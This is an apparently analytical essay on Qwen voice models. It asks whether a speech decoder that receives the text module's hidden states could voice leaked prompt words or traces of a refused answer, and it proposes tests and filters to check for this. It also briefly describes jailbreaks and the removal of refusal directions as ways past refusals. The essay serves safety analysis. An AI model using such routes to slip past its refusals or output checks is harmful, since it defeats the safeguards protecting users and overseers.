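# Voice models whose speech decoder follows a preference-trained text module: can they say what the text never approved?

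## How a text answer becomes speech, and where preference training acts

A voice model is a language model that takes in speech and answers in speech. Earlier voice assistants chained three separate programs: a speech recognizer that transcribed the user's words, a text language model that wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech program that read the reply aloud. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this arrangement cascaded. In the basic version, only text passes between the programs, and the text-to-speech program receives only the reply, not the rest of the conversation.

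Many newer systems integrate text and speech generation. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which Alibaba's Qwen Team released in 2025, a language model called the Thinker takes in the user's audio and writes the answer as text, and a separate model called the Talker produces the speech. The Talker receives both the text and vectors from inside the Thinker. Other systems have no separate Talker and attach extra output layers to one shared model. The term "speech decoder" covers both the separate model and the extra layers.

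Developers usually teach a model what to say and what to refuse through training that judges written text. A speech decoder with access to more than the text could in principle produce speech that nobody judged. Preference training, which makes preferred answers likelier than rejected ones, can also be applied to the speech decoder, although people often say that only the text module gets it. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes preference training for the Talker, the model's speech decoder, aimed at accurate words and well-placed pauses. For the Thinker, its text module, the report describes only training on example conversations.

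### From a spoken question to a spoken reply

Suppose a user asks aloud, "Can I take these pills with wine?", and the model should answer, "Do not mix them." Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives enough figures to follow this exchange. The software converts the recording to 16,000 samples a second and then to a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time. An audio encoder condenses the spectrogram into one vector, or list of numbers, for every 80 milliseconds. Two seconds of speech become 25 vectors, which go into the Thinker.

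The Thinker writes its answer in text tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (151,643 regular entries in Qwen3-Omni). Each token has a token embedding, a vector that the model looks up in a table, so the embedding of "not" is the same in every sentence. A hidden state is another matter. The Thinker computes one at each position from everything it has read so far. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks*, write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

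$$h_i = \mathcal{H}(E_X, e_{1:i})$$

where $E_X$ stands for the user's input, $e_{1:i}$ for the embeddings of the answer's tokens up to position $i$, and $\mathcal{H}$ for the language model. If a second user asks about cleaning a bath with bleach and ammonia, the right answer may again be "Do not mix them." The embeddings of the two answers match one for one. The hidden states differ, because pills and wine went into one set and bleach and ammonia into the other. To choose each token, an output layer turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the cycle.

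The Talker works similarly, but its vocabulary consists of codec tokens, which are discrete codes for short slices of audio. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common scheme that assigns several codes to each time step. The first code carries most of the information, and the later ones add what it left out. In Qwen3-Omni, each time step lasts 80 milliseconds. The Talker predicts the first code, a small attached module predicts the rest, and a convolutional network converts the finished frame, the full set of codes for that step, into a waveform. If "Do not mix them" takes 1.2 seconds to say, the Talker produces 15 frames, each with several codes, for about five text tokens. Pace, pitch, emphasis and any slips come from these extra choices.

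The Talker also starts speaking before the Thinker has finished writing, so it has to set a tone for a sentence that is still incomplete. Qwen Team's account of Qwen2.5-Omni gives this as a reason for passing the Talker more than the words.

### Three methods of training

Thinkers and Talkers both begin by learning to predict the next token across very large datasets. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on good answers, raising the probability of every token in them. The loss sums $-\log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$ over the tokens of a demonstration $y^*$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\pi$ the model's probability. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations from hired labelers, for this step in training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.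 *WavAlign* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes the training signal as dense because each position gets its own correction, but a demonstration contains no example of what to avoid.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies one. Each training item holds a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize

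$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally a copy from before this stage. The ratio $\rho$ measures how much more likely an answer is under the new model than under the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the reference. At the start both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the preferred answer then doubles in probability while the rejected one halves, the loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs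 that the model still ranks the wrong way.

In voice models, the effect of the preference loss depends on what $y$ contains. If $y$ holds text tokens, the loss changes what the model writes. If $x$ already contains the finished text, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are two recordings of it, the loss changes how the model reads that text aloud. When one output mixes text and codec tokens, engineers can compute the loss on the text tokens alone, as Chen and colleagues do.

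Reinforcement learning on a reward lets the model produce its own answers and then scores them. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank outputs, trained a second network (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and adjusted the language model to earn higher scores from it. In the notation of Rafailov and colleagues the aim is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

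where $r$ is the reward and the KL term measures how far the model has drifted from the reference. DPO pursues the same aim without a separate reward model. The reward need not come from people. For the Thinker of Qwen3-Omni, Qwen Team used fixed rules on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and another language model as judge on the rest. In the common form of this training, one score covers the whole answer and every token shares the credit or the blame. That is awkward for speech, which has so many tokens to share it among.

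### Preferences about content and preferences about rendering

The InstructGPT project aimed for helpful, honest and harmless answers. These are content preferences, which concern what the model says, including whether it refuses a dangerous request. Rendering preferences concern how faithfully and naturally a model speaks a given text.

Wang and colleagues provide a clear example of the second. For each spoken prompt, their model writes one text response and generates several candidate recordings of it. The model scores them for emotion, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and naturalness. A limit on word error rate, the proportion of words that a transcript of the audio gets wrong, screens out recordings that stray from the text. Because all the candidates share one text, the comparison does not assess whether the reply should have said something else.

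The Talkers in the Qwen series have had roughly this sort of training. For Qwen3-Omni, Qwen Team applied DPO to pairs of multilingual speech samples to improve stability and generalization across languages. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team based the pairs on human annotations and added rule-based rewards, but the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) does not specify what the annotators judged. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes training on pairs of whole spoken responses chosen by a combination of semantic, acoustic and stylistic rewards, so a judgment about content also affects the speech.

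Rendering preferences also affect safety. A penalty on word error rate applies to any spoken word that departs from the text, harmless or not. So, at least on prompts like those in the training data, it discourages added speech even if nobody designed it with dangerous content in mind.

### When the text does not settle the audio

Let $x$ be the prompt, including the user's audio and the earlier conversation, $y$ the text of the answer, $h$ the Thinker's hidden states and $a$ the audio. One kind of speech decoder draws its audio from $p(a \mid y)$. The text-to-speech program in a cascade works this way. *Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that interleaves silent reasoning with its spoken answer. Its equations present the model's Talker as the same kind of decoder, with codec tokens that are a function of the response tokens alone. The other kind draws from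 $p(a \mid y, h, x)$.

The second expression appears to have two additional ingredients, but $h$ is a by-product of the other two. With the Thinker's weights fixed, $h = f(x, y)$. Feed in the same prompt and the same text twice, and the same hidden states come out. It follows that

$$p(a \mid y, h, x) = p(a \mid y, x)$$

and the hidden states add no new source of randomness. Their effect is to carry the prompt to the speech decoder. Conditional mutual information, $I(a; x \mid y)$, expresses this as a quantity: how much the audio reveals about the prompt to someone who already has the text. For a decoder that receives only text it is zero. For one that receives text and hidden states,

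$$0 \le I(a; x \mid y) \le I(h; x \mid y)$$

because the audio cannot reveal more about the prompt than the hidden states contain. A decoder that also receives the user's audio directly escapes even that upper limit.

Wang and colleagues send the hidden states through a narrow bottleneck and add random noise there, so some new randomness does enter their system. They want the bottleneck to keep emphasis and prosody and discard wording, and they add a penalty against what they call "lexical leakage". They worry about duplicating words that the text already supplies, which is a milder problem than adding words from outside it. Still, the penalty would be pointless unless the hidden states carried wording as well as emphasis and prosody.

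The two users, one asking about bleach and the other about wine, both get the text answer "Do not mix them". If the decoder receives only that text, it has the same distribution of recordings for both users, so a tester can check the sentence once, with enough samples. If the decoder also has access to the prompt, it may sound urgent about bleach and relaxed about wine, and it might be able to say the word "bleach" even though the text never mentions it. The tester then has to cover prompts as well as sentences.

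Content training changes the Thinker's weights, which changes $f$ and therefore the hidden states for a given prompt and text. A speech decoder that receives those states then works from altered inputs, although a text-only loss does not measure the resulting audio. The algebra allows for a decoder that speaks what it has access to, but it does not establish that a decoder will do so, and training may prevent it.

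### Three kinds of unapproved speech

Unapproved speech means words, tone or voice in the audio that the text does not contain or determine. The simplest kind is a misread or dropped word. The Qwen Team lists skipped words, incorrect pronunciations and ambiguous renderings of numbers among the faults that Qwen3.5-Omni's design should reduce, and attributes them to a mismatch between the rates of text and speech tokens. Even a decoder that receives only text can drop the "not" from "Do not mix them", so the listener hears the opposite of what the Thinker wrote.

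Added words are harder to interpret. A text-only decoder can repeat a syllable or insert a stray phrase, and Qwen Team traces hallucinations in the Qwen2.5-Omni Talker to faulty labels and mispronunciations in its training data. But except by coincidence, a text-only decoder cannot add a detail specific to the prompt that can't be inferred from the text. If the audio names a medicine that appears only in the user's question, or includes part of an answer that the text module refused to give, that is far stronger evidence than a stutter that the decoder has a source of information besides the text.

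Another kind is tone or voice that changes the message. Arora and colleagues give sarcasm as an example of prosody indicating that a speaker may mean the opposite of the words. A mocking voice changes the advice in "Do not mix them." The voice itself can also matter, for instance if it imitates a particular person. This kind differs from the other two because designers want some of it. Qwen Team intends the Talker to adjust prosody, loudness and emotion to the conversation. The usual check, text-speech consistency, misses this kind because it compares a transcript of the audio with the text the model wrote, and the transcript of a sarcastic warning matches that text. Automatic judges of sound are a weak substitute, since Chen and colleagues found that reward models agree with people less, and less stably, on acoustic quality than on meaning.

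### What to ask of each model

How far approval of the text covers the speech depends on the model, and three questions sort the cases:

1. What does the speech decoder receive beyond the text of the answer?
2. Has training given it any reason to speak that additional material?
3. Has anyone observed it doing so?

The architecture description or code shows what the speech decoder receives as input, while the losses and data show how it is trained to use that input. Training on recordings whose words match the text strongly pushes the decoder to keep to those words, even if it receives the whole conversation. A reward for expressive speech encourages it to use the conversation for tone. A preference loss on text tokens alone does not directly push its codec tokens toward either behavior.

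Observation is the most demanding of the three. A mismatch between transcript and text may come from the speech decoder or from an error by the recognizer that made the transcript, and an ordinary misreading looks the same in the transcript as a more serious failure. A sharper test would keep the text fixed, swap in the hidden states from a different prompt, and compare many recordings from each condition. If words from the second prompt then appeared in the audio, they could only have come from the hidden states, provided the decoder had no other access to that prompt.

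## Qwen2.5-Omni: a Talker that reads hidden states and text

Qwen2.5-Omni's code is public, so we can check exactly what its Talker receives. According to Qwen Team's technical report, the Talker takes in the Thinker's hidden states and the embeddings of the tokens the Thinker sampled, and it shares the Thinker's conversation history. The implementation in Transformers, an open-source library for running language models, also shows which layer the hidden states come from, how the code combines them with the embeddings, and how much of the user's prompt is included. The Talker gets a vector for every position in the prompt and for every token of the answer.

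### The path from Thinker to Talker

The released code runs the Thinker until it finishes its answer and stores the vectors it computes along the way. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, these are the output of the embedding step followed by the output of each layer. With the documented default of 28 layers, that makes 29 vectors per position, each with 3,584 numbers. The code uses only the first and last of these for the Talker. The first is the token embedding, and the last is the top layer's hidden state, which the Thinker's output layer also turns into probabilities for the next token.

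The code then adds the two vectors, giving $e_i + h_i$ for the answer token at position $i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $h_i$ is the hidden state at the same position. The Thinker computes $h_i$ after reading token $i$ and uses it to predict token $i+1$, so each sum contains information about both the token already chosen and the next one. In "Do not mix them.", for example, the embedding of "not" is added to the state from which the Thinker predicted "mix".

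The Talker's input begins with the sums for the whole prompt, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any earlier turns and the latest question. A marker for the selected voice follows, and then the sum for the first token of the answer. From there the Talker produces one codec token per step. Its input at step $t$, while answer tokens remain, is

$$s_t = W\,(c_{t-1} + e_t + h_t) + b$$

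where $c_{t-1}$ is the embedding of the codec token it has just produced (a start marker at the first step), and $W$ and $b$ are a learned projection into the Talker's own vector space. Qwen Team calls this a dual-track design and credits Mini-Omni, a small open voice model, as the inspiration. Once the answer tokens run out, the code supplies an end marker and then a padding vector, which it repeats until the speech is over.

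The Talker receives text much faster than it produces speech. The settings that Hugging Face lists imply that each codec token covers 20 milliseconds, because each token covers two spectrogram frames, the last stage produces 240 audio samples per frame, and the output has 24,000 samples a second. If "Do not mix them." takes 1.2 seconds to say, the Talker has to produce 60 codec tokens. It receives the five text tokens in the first five steps and the end marker in the sixth. For the other 54 steps, the text side of the input is padding, and the Talker has to use information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. It also has to keep track of which words it has already spoken. Attention also reaches the prompt, and nothing in the architecture stops the Talker from using the question while it pronounces the answer.

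How directly the question reaches the Talker depends on whether the user typed or spoke it. For a typed question, the sums contain the plain embedding of each word, as they do for the answer. A spoken question has no word tokens. At the audio positions, the library's first version of the code added the audio encoder's output to the hidden states. Later versions replace that output with zeros and keep the hidden states, so the Talker no longer gets a direct encoding of the recording but still gets the Thinker's processed representation of it at every audio position.

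This makes the upper limit given earlier less reassuring. Under that limit, the audio cannot reveal more about the prompt than the hidden states contain. In Qwen2.5-Omni, those include the states at every position of the question as well as the five for "Do not mix them." For typed prompts, the Talker also receives the question's tokens. The limit still holds for all these inputs together, but it rules out hardly anything that a tester would worry about.

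The code's usage instructions suggest that the prompt affects the sound. They tell developers who want speech to use a particular system prompt, which introduces the model as a virtual human able to generate text and speech, and warn that the audio may otherwise not work as expected. Changing this prompt, which is not part of the answer, changes the start of the Talker's input and the hidden states at every later position. The warning does not specify what goes wrong, so it is weak evidence about whether the spoken words change, but it would be odd for a decoder that depended only on the answer's text to require a particular system prompt.

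The module that turns the Talker's codec tokens into a waveform receives only those tokens and some stored data about the chosen voice (a speaker vector and a reference spectrogram). It has no access to the conversation, so any spoken word that is missing from the text must come from the Talker, apart from distortions in the final conversion. The stored data also partly determines the voice, since the original checkpoint came with two voices, Chelsie and Ethan, and the waveform module does not receive the user's recording.

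With the default settings, the speech can be cut off before the text ends. The Thinker may write up to 1,024 text tokens, but the Talker stops after 4,096 codec tokens, or about 82 seconds, which fits roughly 200 words at an ordinary speaking pace. If the Thinker writes 400 words with a safety warning at the end, the listener will not hear the warning, even if a reviewer approved the text with the warning included.

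A later model combines the same two ingredients differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexOmni*, follow the Thinker-Talker structure but give each input its own projection before adding them:

$$f_{\text{text}}(e_i) + f_{\text{hidden}}(h_i)$$

With separate projections for the hidden states and the text, training can reduce the hidden states' contribution without changing the text's. If $f_{\text{hidden}}$ shrank to zero, the Talker would receive only the text. Qwen2.5-Omni instead applies one matrix $W$ to the sum of the text embedding and the hidden state, giving $We_i + Wh_i$. This matrix can discard the hidden state and keep the embedding only to the extent that the two kinds of vector lie along different directions. The Talker's later layers may still learn to ignore whatever remains of the hidden state.

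Huang and colleagues also build the Talker's input from the assistant's own tokens and its past speech. This input has no positions for the user's words, so they can influence the speech only through the hidden states of the answer. They therefore have much less opportunity to affect the speech than in Qwen2.5-Omni. A Talker can thus receive hidden states without receiving the whole prompt.

### Why the team passes on both

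Qwen Team gives separate reasons for including hidden states and sampled tokens. It includes hidden states because the Talker has to set a tone while the Thinker is still writing. If an answer opens with "Well,", either good or bad news could follow, and the two call for different voices. The hidden state after "Well," depends on the whole question and already makes some continuations more likely than others, so a Talker that reads it can start in a suitable tone.

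The released code does not depend on this, because it runs the Thinker to completion before starting the Talker. But the Talker still gets the answer one token at a time, and it produces its first codec token before receiving the second word. A short answer is fully fed in within roughly the first tenth of a second of speech, but a 100-token answer takes two seconds, and by then the opening tone is already set. So the argument also applies outside live streaming, though less strongly.

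The second reason is that hidden states mainly reflect meaning, so words with similar meanings can have similar hidden states even when they sound nothing alike. A Thinker can treat "sofa" and "couch" as near-equivalents in most sentences, but a Talker has to pronounce one of them. With only the hidden state, it might pick the wrong one, and the error would be worse if the words were two drug names or two days of the week. The embedding of the sampled token removes this ambiguity because every token has its own entry in the embedding table.

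Both are design arguments, and the technical report includes no experiment that removes one of the inputs and measures the effect. The second argument is stronger, since a speech decoder clearly needs to know which word to say. The first shows that hidden states could help with tone, but not that a Talker needs them, and the team stopped passing the answer's hidden states to the Talker in its next model, Qwen3-Omni.

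The first argument also raises a safety concern. The hidden state is useful because it contains information that the text so far does not. For the Talker to anticipate an apologetic ending, for example, that ending must be partly predictable from the hidden state. The same vector can also carry information about endings that the Thinker never generated.

### A refusal sampled at 0.70

Suppose a user types a request for something dangerous. The Thinker reads it, and the hidden state at the last position of the prompt gives the first token of the answer a 0.70 probability of being "I" (as in "I can't help with that"), a 0.25 probability of being "Sure" (the start of a compliant answer), and a 0.05 probability of being anything else. The software samples "I", and the answer goes on to refuse.

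The state at this position does not depend on which token the software samples. If it had drawn "Sure", as it would in a quarter of attempts, the vector would have been identical. Anyone who has the vector and the Thinker's output layer can recover both probabilities, but the text shows only the token that was drawn. The output layer computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the score for "I" is higher than the score for "Sure" by $\ln(0.70/0.25)$, or about 1.03.

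A Talker that received only this state could not determine which opening the Thinker had written. If it always chose the likelier one, it would be wrong 30% of the time. If it sampled its own word from the same probabilities, it would agree with the Thinker only about 55% of the time ($0.70^2 + 0.25^2$, plus a small amount for the remaining words). In 17.5% of cases ($0.70 \times 0.25$), the text would open with a refusal and the audio with "Sure". The team's second argument matters most here, because the sampled token prevents this serious mismatch as well as an awkward choice between synonyms.

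In the released code, the Talker receives this state with the last position of the prompt, not with the word "I". After the voice marker, it receives the embedding of "I" added to a new state, which the Thinker computed with "I" as input. The Thinker predicts the second word from that new state, and by then a compliant opening may have almost no probability left, with "can't" at 0.97, say. The earlier state, which records the near miss, stays at its one prompt position, and the Talker's attention can reach it at any later step.

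From this hidden state, a Talker could detect that the Thinker's prediction was uncertain, and perhaps sound hesitant. It could in principle recover "Sure" as the second most likely token. It could also find traces of the request's subject, since the request also affects the small probabilities of thousands of other tokens. But the state would not supply the dangerous answer. A probability of 0.25 on "Sure" predicts only one word. To produce the answer, the Thinker would have to run again for each of the hundreds of tokens after "Sure", and it does not do this when it refuses.

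Words from the request are easier for the Talker to leak. Because the user typed them, they are in the Talker's input as plain embeddings. The Talker could repeat "bleach" from the question by copying from the wrong part of its input, without decoding faint probabilities.

Training pushes against both. In its first stage of training the Talker learns to predict the codec tokens of recorded answers, given the context and the text. Take a large set of training examples in which the Thinker's state splits 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 between openings, and in which the written openings occur in those proportions. The recording follows the written token every time. It follows the state's favorite only 70% of the time. A Talker that predicted the opening from the state alone would have an average loss of at least

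$$-(0.70\ln 0.70 + 0.25\ln 0.25 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.75$$

on that choice, counting the remaining 0.05 as a single option. A Talker that used the token could bring that part of the loss to zero. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the loss, will favor the token. The same reasoning covers the words of the question. A recording of the answer seldom contains a word from the question unless the answer's text contains it too, so copying from the question raises the loss.

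This is a strong reason to expect the Talker to say what the Thinker wrote, but it rests on the training examples. If those contain few refusals, the Talker will have trained on few cases that pair a harmful request in the prompt with a short refusal in the answer. It would then have to generalize from other examples that the answer's tokens determine the spoken words. It probably does, because the rule is simple and every clean example supports it, but the training loss alone cannot guarantee this.

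Faulty training examples, which Qwen Team blames for the Talker's hallucinations, also weaken its training to keep to the text. Suppose the prompt contains a question about bleach and a recorded speaker answers "Do not mix bleach with it", but the transcript has only "Do not mix it". On this recording, a Talker that takes the missing words from the question gets a lower loss than one that keeps to the text. Unlike random errors, errors that the conversation helps to predict could teach the Talker to do this, and a dataset of real dialogues is likely to contain some.

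### What the published training rewards

The report describes post-training, the stages after initial training on large datasets, separately for the two modules. The Thinker gets instruction tuning through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, some in text alone and others involving images, audio or a mixture. The report describes no DPO or reinforcement learning for the Thinker.

The Talker is trained in three stages. In the first, it learns speech continuation by predicting the next codec token across a large set of dialogues with spoken responses, alongside text supervision similar to the Thinker's. The stated aims are to map meaning to speech in the order of the content, and to suit the manner of speaking to the context, including prosody, emotion and accent. The team also tries to separate the voice from the wording, so that the model does not associate an unusual phrase with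 a particular speaker. The second stage is DPO. The third is speaker fine-tuning, which teaches the Talker specific voices and makes it sound more natural.

No training stage for either module involves content preferences. The Thinker may have inherited some, because the team initialized it from the Qwen2.5 family of text models. Qwen Team gave the instruction-tuned members of that family preference training, with harmlessness among the criteria. The omni report names Qwen2.5 as the starting point without specifying an instruction-tuned version, and the team then trained the Thinker extensively on images, audio and video. Refusals in Qwen2.5-Omni come from the Thinker, which could have acquired them from its starting weights, from refusals among the example conversations, or from both.

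For the DPO stage, the team started from requests and response texts that came with reference speech, and built triplets $(x, y_w, y_l)$. Here $x$ is the input sequence including the text to be spoken, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are a better and a worse generated speech sequence. The ranking used word error rate and the rate of errors in pauses at punctuation. Word error rate has a standard formula:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

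$S$ is the number of words replaced by others, $D$ the number dropped, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number in the reference text. In the earlier example, "Do not mix them.", $N = 4$. A recording that matches the text scores 0, while one that drops "not" or adds "bleach" scores 25%. Both would rank below the accurate recording, and DPO would then make recordings like them less likely. If the text were a ten-word refusal, a recording that read it correctly and then added twenty words of forbidden instructions would score 200%.

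So this DPO pushes the Talker towards the text, as any penalty on word error rate should, and the longest departures rank lowest.

The team measured the effect on Seed-TTS-eval, a public test of reading text aloud in the voice of a short sample:

| Test set | Word error rate before DPO | After DPO | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.70% | 1.42% | 16% |
| English | 2.72% | 2.33% | 14% |
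| Hard sentences | 7.97% | 6.54% | 18% |

The improvement is consistent and moderate. After DPO, roughly one word in 43 is still wrong on the English set and one in 15 on the hard set, although the speech recognizer that made the transcripts caused some of those errors. These figures are for the Talker before speaker fine-tuning, which could have raised or lowered them.

The benchmark scores do not measure leakage from a conversation, because the model receives only a voice sample and a sentence to read. The test includes no dangerous question, no refusal, and no runner-up answer in the hidden states. A Talker could score perfectly and still behave differently when the prompt contains a dangerous question. The reason to expect good behavior in that case is how the DPO pairs were ranked. The benchmark shows only that the training worked as intended on ordinary reading.

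DPO learns only from recordings that the Talker generated. If none of the candidates for a given text contained words from the prompt, no pair could teach the Talker to avoid them. That would suggest the failure was rare during training, but it would also mean that the penalty on added words mostly applied to stutters, repetitions and skipped syllables. A rare failure triggered only by harmful requests would be corrected directly only if the team had included such requests, and the report does not mention any.

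Word error rate doesn't measure tone, and the pause score measures only a small part of it. But the first stage of training rewards the Talker for matching its prosody and emotion to the context. Training therefore encourages the Talker to use what the hidden states add to the text when setting its tone, but to disregard it when choosing words. If the Thinker refuses in writing while its hidden states lean towards agreement, a reluctant or even friendly voice is more plausible than a spoken recipe.

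### What a refusing model still represents

The 0.70 example assumed that a hidden state can retain a harmful request while the model refuses it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, supports this for text models. It found that hidden states encoded harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's instruction, and the decision to refuse mainly at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer. Shifting the states along the direction associated with harmfulness made the models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting them along the refusal direction produced refusals without changing how harmful the models judged the instructions to be. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) worked by weakening the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

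Both positions are in the prompt, and Qwen2.5-Omni's code sends the Talker the top-layer state at every prompt position. If the Thinker resembles the text models in that study, its Talker receives traces of both the judgment that the request is dangerous and the decision to refuse.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, removing one direction from the hidden states made the model stop refusing harmful requests, so refusal training had left the ability to answer in place. With the direction removed, the model still wrote its answer one token at a time, passing each through all of its layers and drawing on knowledge in its weights. The Talker does not have the Thinker's weights. It gets only the states that the Thinker computed on the way to its refusal, and the experiment does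 not show that a Talker could read the harmful answer from those states.

To speak a dangerous answer, then, the Talker would have to reconstruct it from those states or supply it from its own training, which mostly taught it how to speak. Neither seems likely for a long technical procedure. A single word or a short fact is easier to imagine, particularly if the user mentioned it. The Talker also receives states from the top layer, which serve above all to predict the next token, whereas Arditi and colleagues took their direction from earlier layers. Information that is easy to find in the middle of a network may be harder to find at the end.

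A researcher can detect harmfulness in a hidden state by training a small classifier, called a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the Talker uses it. Nobody trained the Talker to find that information, and all its training on which words to say taught it to follow the sampled tokens.

The released code would make the swap test described earlier fairly easy, since it assembles the Talker's input from separate pieces. A tester could save the vectors from a run about wine and a run about bleach, both with the answer "Do not mix them.", and then give the Talker the prompt vectors from one run and the answer's states from the other. If the Talker said "bleach" only when the prompt vectors came from the bleach run, it would be copying from the question, and developers could stop it by blanking those positions. If it said "bleach" only when the answer's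 states came from that run, developers would have to stop passing on those states or retrain the Talker to ignore them. Qwen Team's report doesn't include such a test; its content-consistency scores are word error rates on supplied sentences, like those in the table above.

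## Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni: removing the text hidden states

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Thinker sent the Talker a hidden state along with every word of the answer. In Qwen3-Omni, which Qwen Team released in September 2025, the Talker receives the answer only as text tokens. This removes the most direct way for a rejected answer to affect the speech, but the Talker still receives the conversation history and internal features for the user's audio and video.

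### Reasons for the change

Qwen Team gives two reasons. First, for text, "discrete tokens and embeddings are effectively information-equivalent", so the Talker should lose nothing by working from tokens. Second, some speech has to match a sound or a picture. For example, when the model translates a Spanish speaker into English, a listener may want to hear the speaker's own rhythm and timbre (the quality that makes a voice recognizable), which the English words don't contain.

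The team also says that because the Talker takes ordinary text, other software can edit the Thinker's output before the Talker speaks it. A retrieval system can add a fact, a function call can fill in today's weather, and a safety filter can replace a sentence. Developers can also give each module its own system prompt, one for what the Thinker writes and one for how the Talker sounds.

None of this addresses the team's earlier argument that hidden states help the Talker set a tone before the sentence is complete. Qwen3-Omni relies on conversation history and audio features for tone, and its design section does not discuss that argument.

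### Testing the claim of equivalence

The claim is correct for token embeddings. As long as no two tokens share an embedding, anyone who has the vector $e(y)$ can recover the token $y$, and the token fixes the vector. Writing $H(a \mid b)$ for the uncertainty that remains about $a$ once $b$ is known,

$$H(y \mid e(y)) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(e(y) \mid y) = 0$$

Hidden states do not satisfy the second equation, because they also depend on the prompt. Suppose the Thinker writes "Do not mix them." only in reply to the earlier questions about wine and bleach, and equally often to each. The text then leaves one bit of uncertainty about which question the user asked. If the hidden states differ between the two questions, they remove that uncertainty, so $I(h; x \mid y)$ is one bit. The equivalence argument therefore justifies swapping embeddings for tokens, which changes nothing, but the team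 removed hidden states, which it calls "high-level text representations", and those are not equivalent to tokens.

A weaker version of the argument does hold. Because the prompt and the text determine the hidden states, a module with both could in principle recompute them, but it would have to do the Thinker's work. Both modules are mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their weights for each token. The Thinker has about 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, and the Talker has a tenth of each. At that size, the Talker probably misses much of what the Thinker works out about a request.

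Removing the text hidden states may make the speech less expressive, but it helps with containment. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the Talker could draw on traces of a refused answer in vectors that the Thinker had already computed. In Qwen3-Omni, it would have to compute most of such an answer itself, using a much smaller network that Qwen Team trained to produce speech.

### Which vectors still reach the Talker

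Descriptions of the new design seem to conflict. Qwen Team's architecture section limits the Talker's conditioning to "audio and visual multimodal features", but the caption of its overview figure describes the Talker as receiving "high-level representations directly from Thinker". Red Hat's (2026) guide to serving the model describes the Talker as generating audio codes from the Thinker's hidden states. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models on servers, lists both hidden states and embeddings as inputs.

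The vLLM description fits the rest of Qwen Team's account best. The team's section on speech generation lists the Talker's context as earlier text tokens, multimodal representations and the incoming text of the current answer. Its section on streaming adds that the Thinker's output representations for each chunk of input go straight to the Talker. Most likely, a user turn supplies an embedding for each typed word and a Thinker vector for each chunk of audio or visual input, while an assistant turn supplies only embeddings. The caption would then be right about audio and video but out of date about text. This is an inference from the team's prose, so a developer whose safety case depends on it should check the code that assembles the Talker's input.

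The audio features may contain more than sound. In the Thinker code that Hugging Face (2025) publishes, the audio encoder's vectors replace placeholder embeddings in the input sequence and then pass through the same layers as the text. If the Talker's features come from after those layers, the feature for the last slice of a spoken question can reflect the whole question, the earlier conversation and the Thinker's system prompt. In that case, the two system prompts are less independent than they look. The feature cannot reflect the answer, because the Thinker has not yet written it.

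This changes the earlier example of a refusal that might have begun with "Sure". The probabilities of both openings came from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. That position holds a formatting token, which counts as text, so on the most likely reading the Talker now gets only that token's embedding, and the hidden state that made "Sure" the second most likely opening stays inside the Thinker. If the user typed the request and sent no audio or images, the Talker gets no hidden states.

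If Qwen3-Omni follows the pattern that Zhao and colleagues found in text models, the features of a spoken request, by contrast, could encode that the request is dangerous. The decision to refuse would be encoded mainly at the formatting tokens after the request, so it would reach the Talker only through the words of the answer.

### A filter between the two modules

Filtering the text was awkward in Qwen2.5-Omni because its Talker needs a hidden state for every token. Suppose the Thinker writes a reply that gives a dangerous dose, and a filter replaces it with "I can't help with that." The available hidden states belong to the rejected reply, so engineers would have to run the Thinker again over the replacement. In Qwen3-Omni, they can look up the embeddings of the new tokens and pass those to the Talker, which never receives the rejected reply.

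The filter delays speech because it has to check text before releasing it. By Qwen Team's theoretical figures for a single audio request, speech can begin 234 milliseconds after the user finishes, and the Thinker generates 75 tokens a second. Waiting for 15 more tokens adds 200 milliseconds, plus the filter's own running time, which nearly doubles the delay. A filter that releases words sooner may let the user hear the harmless first half of a sentence before it blocks the second half.

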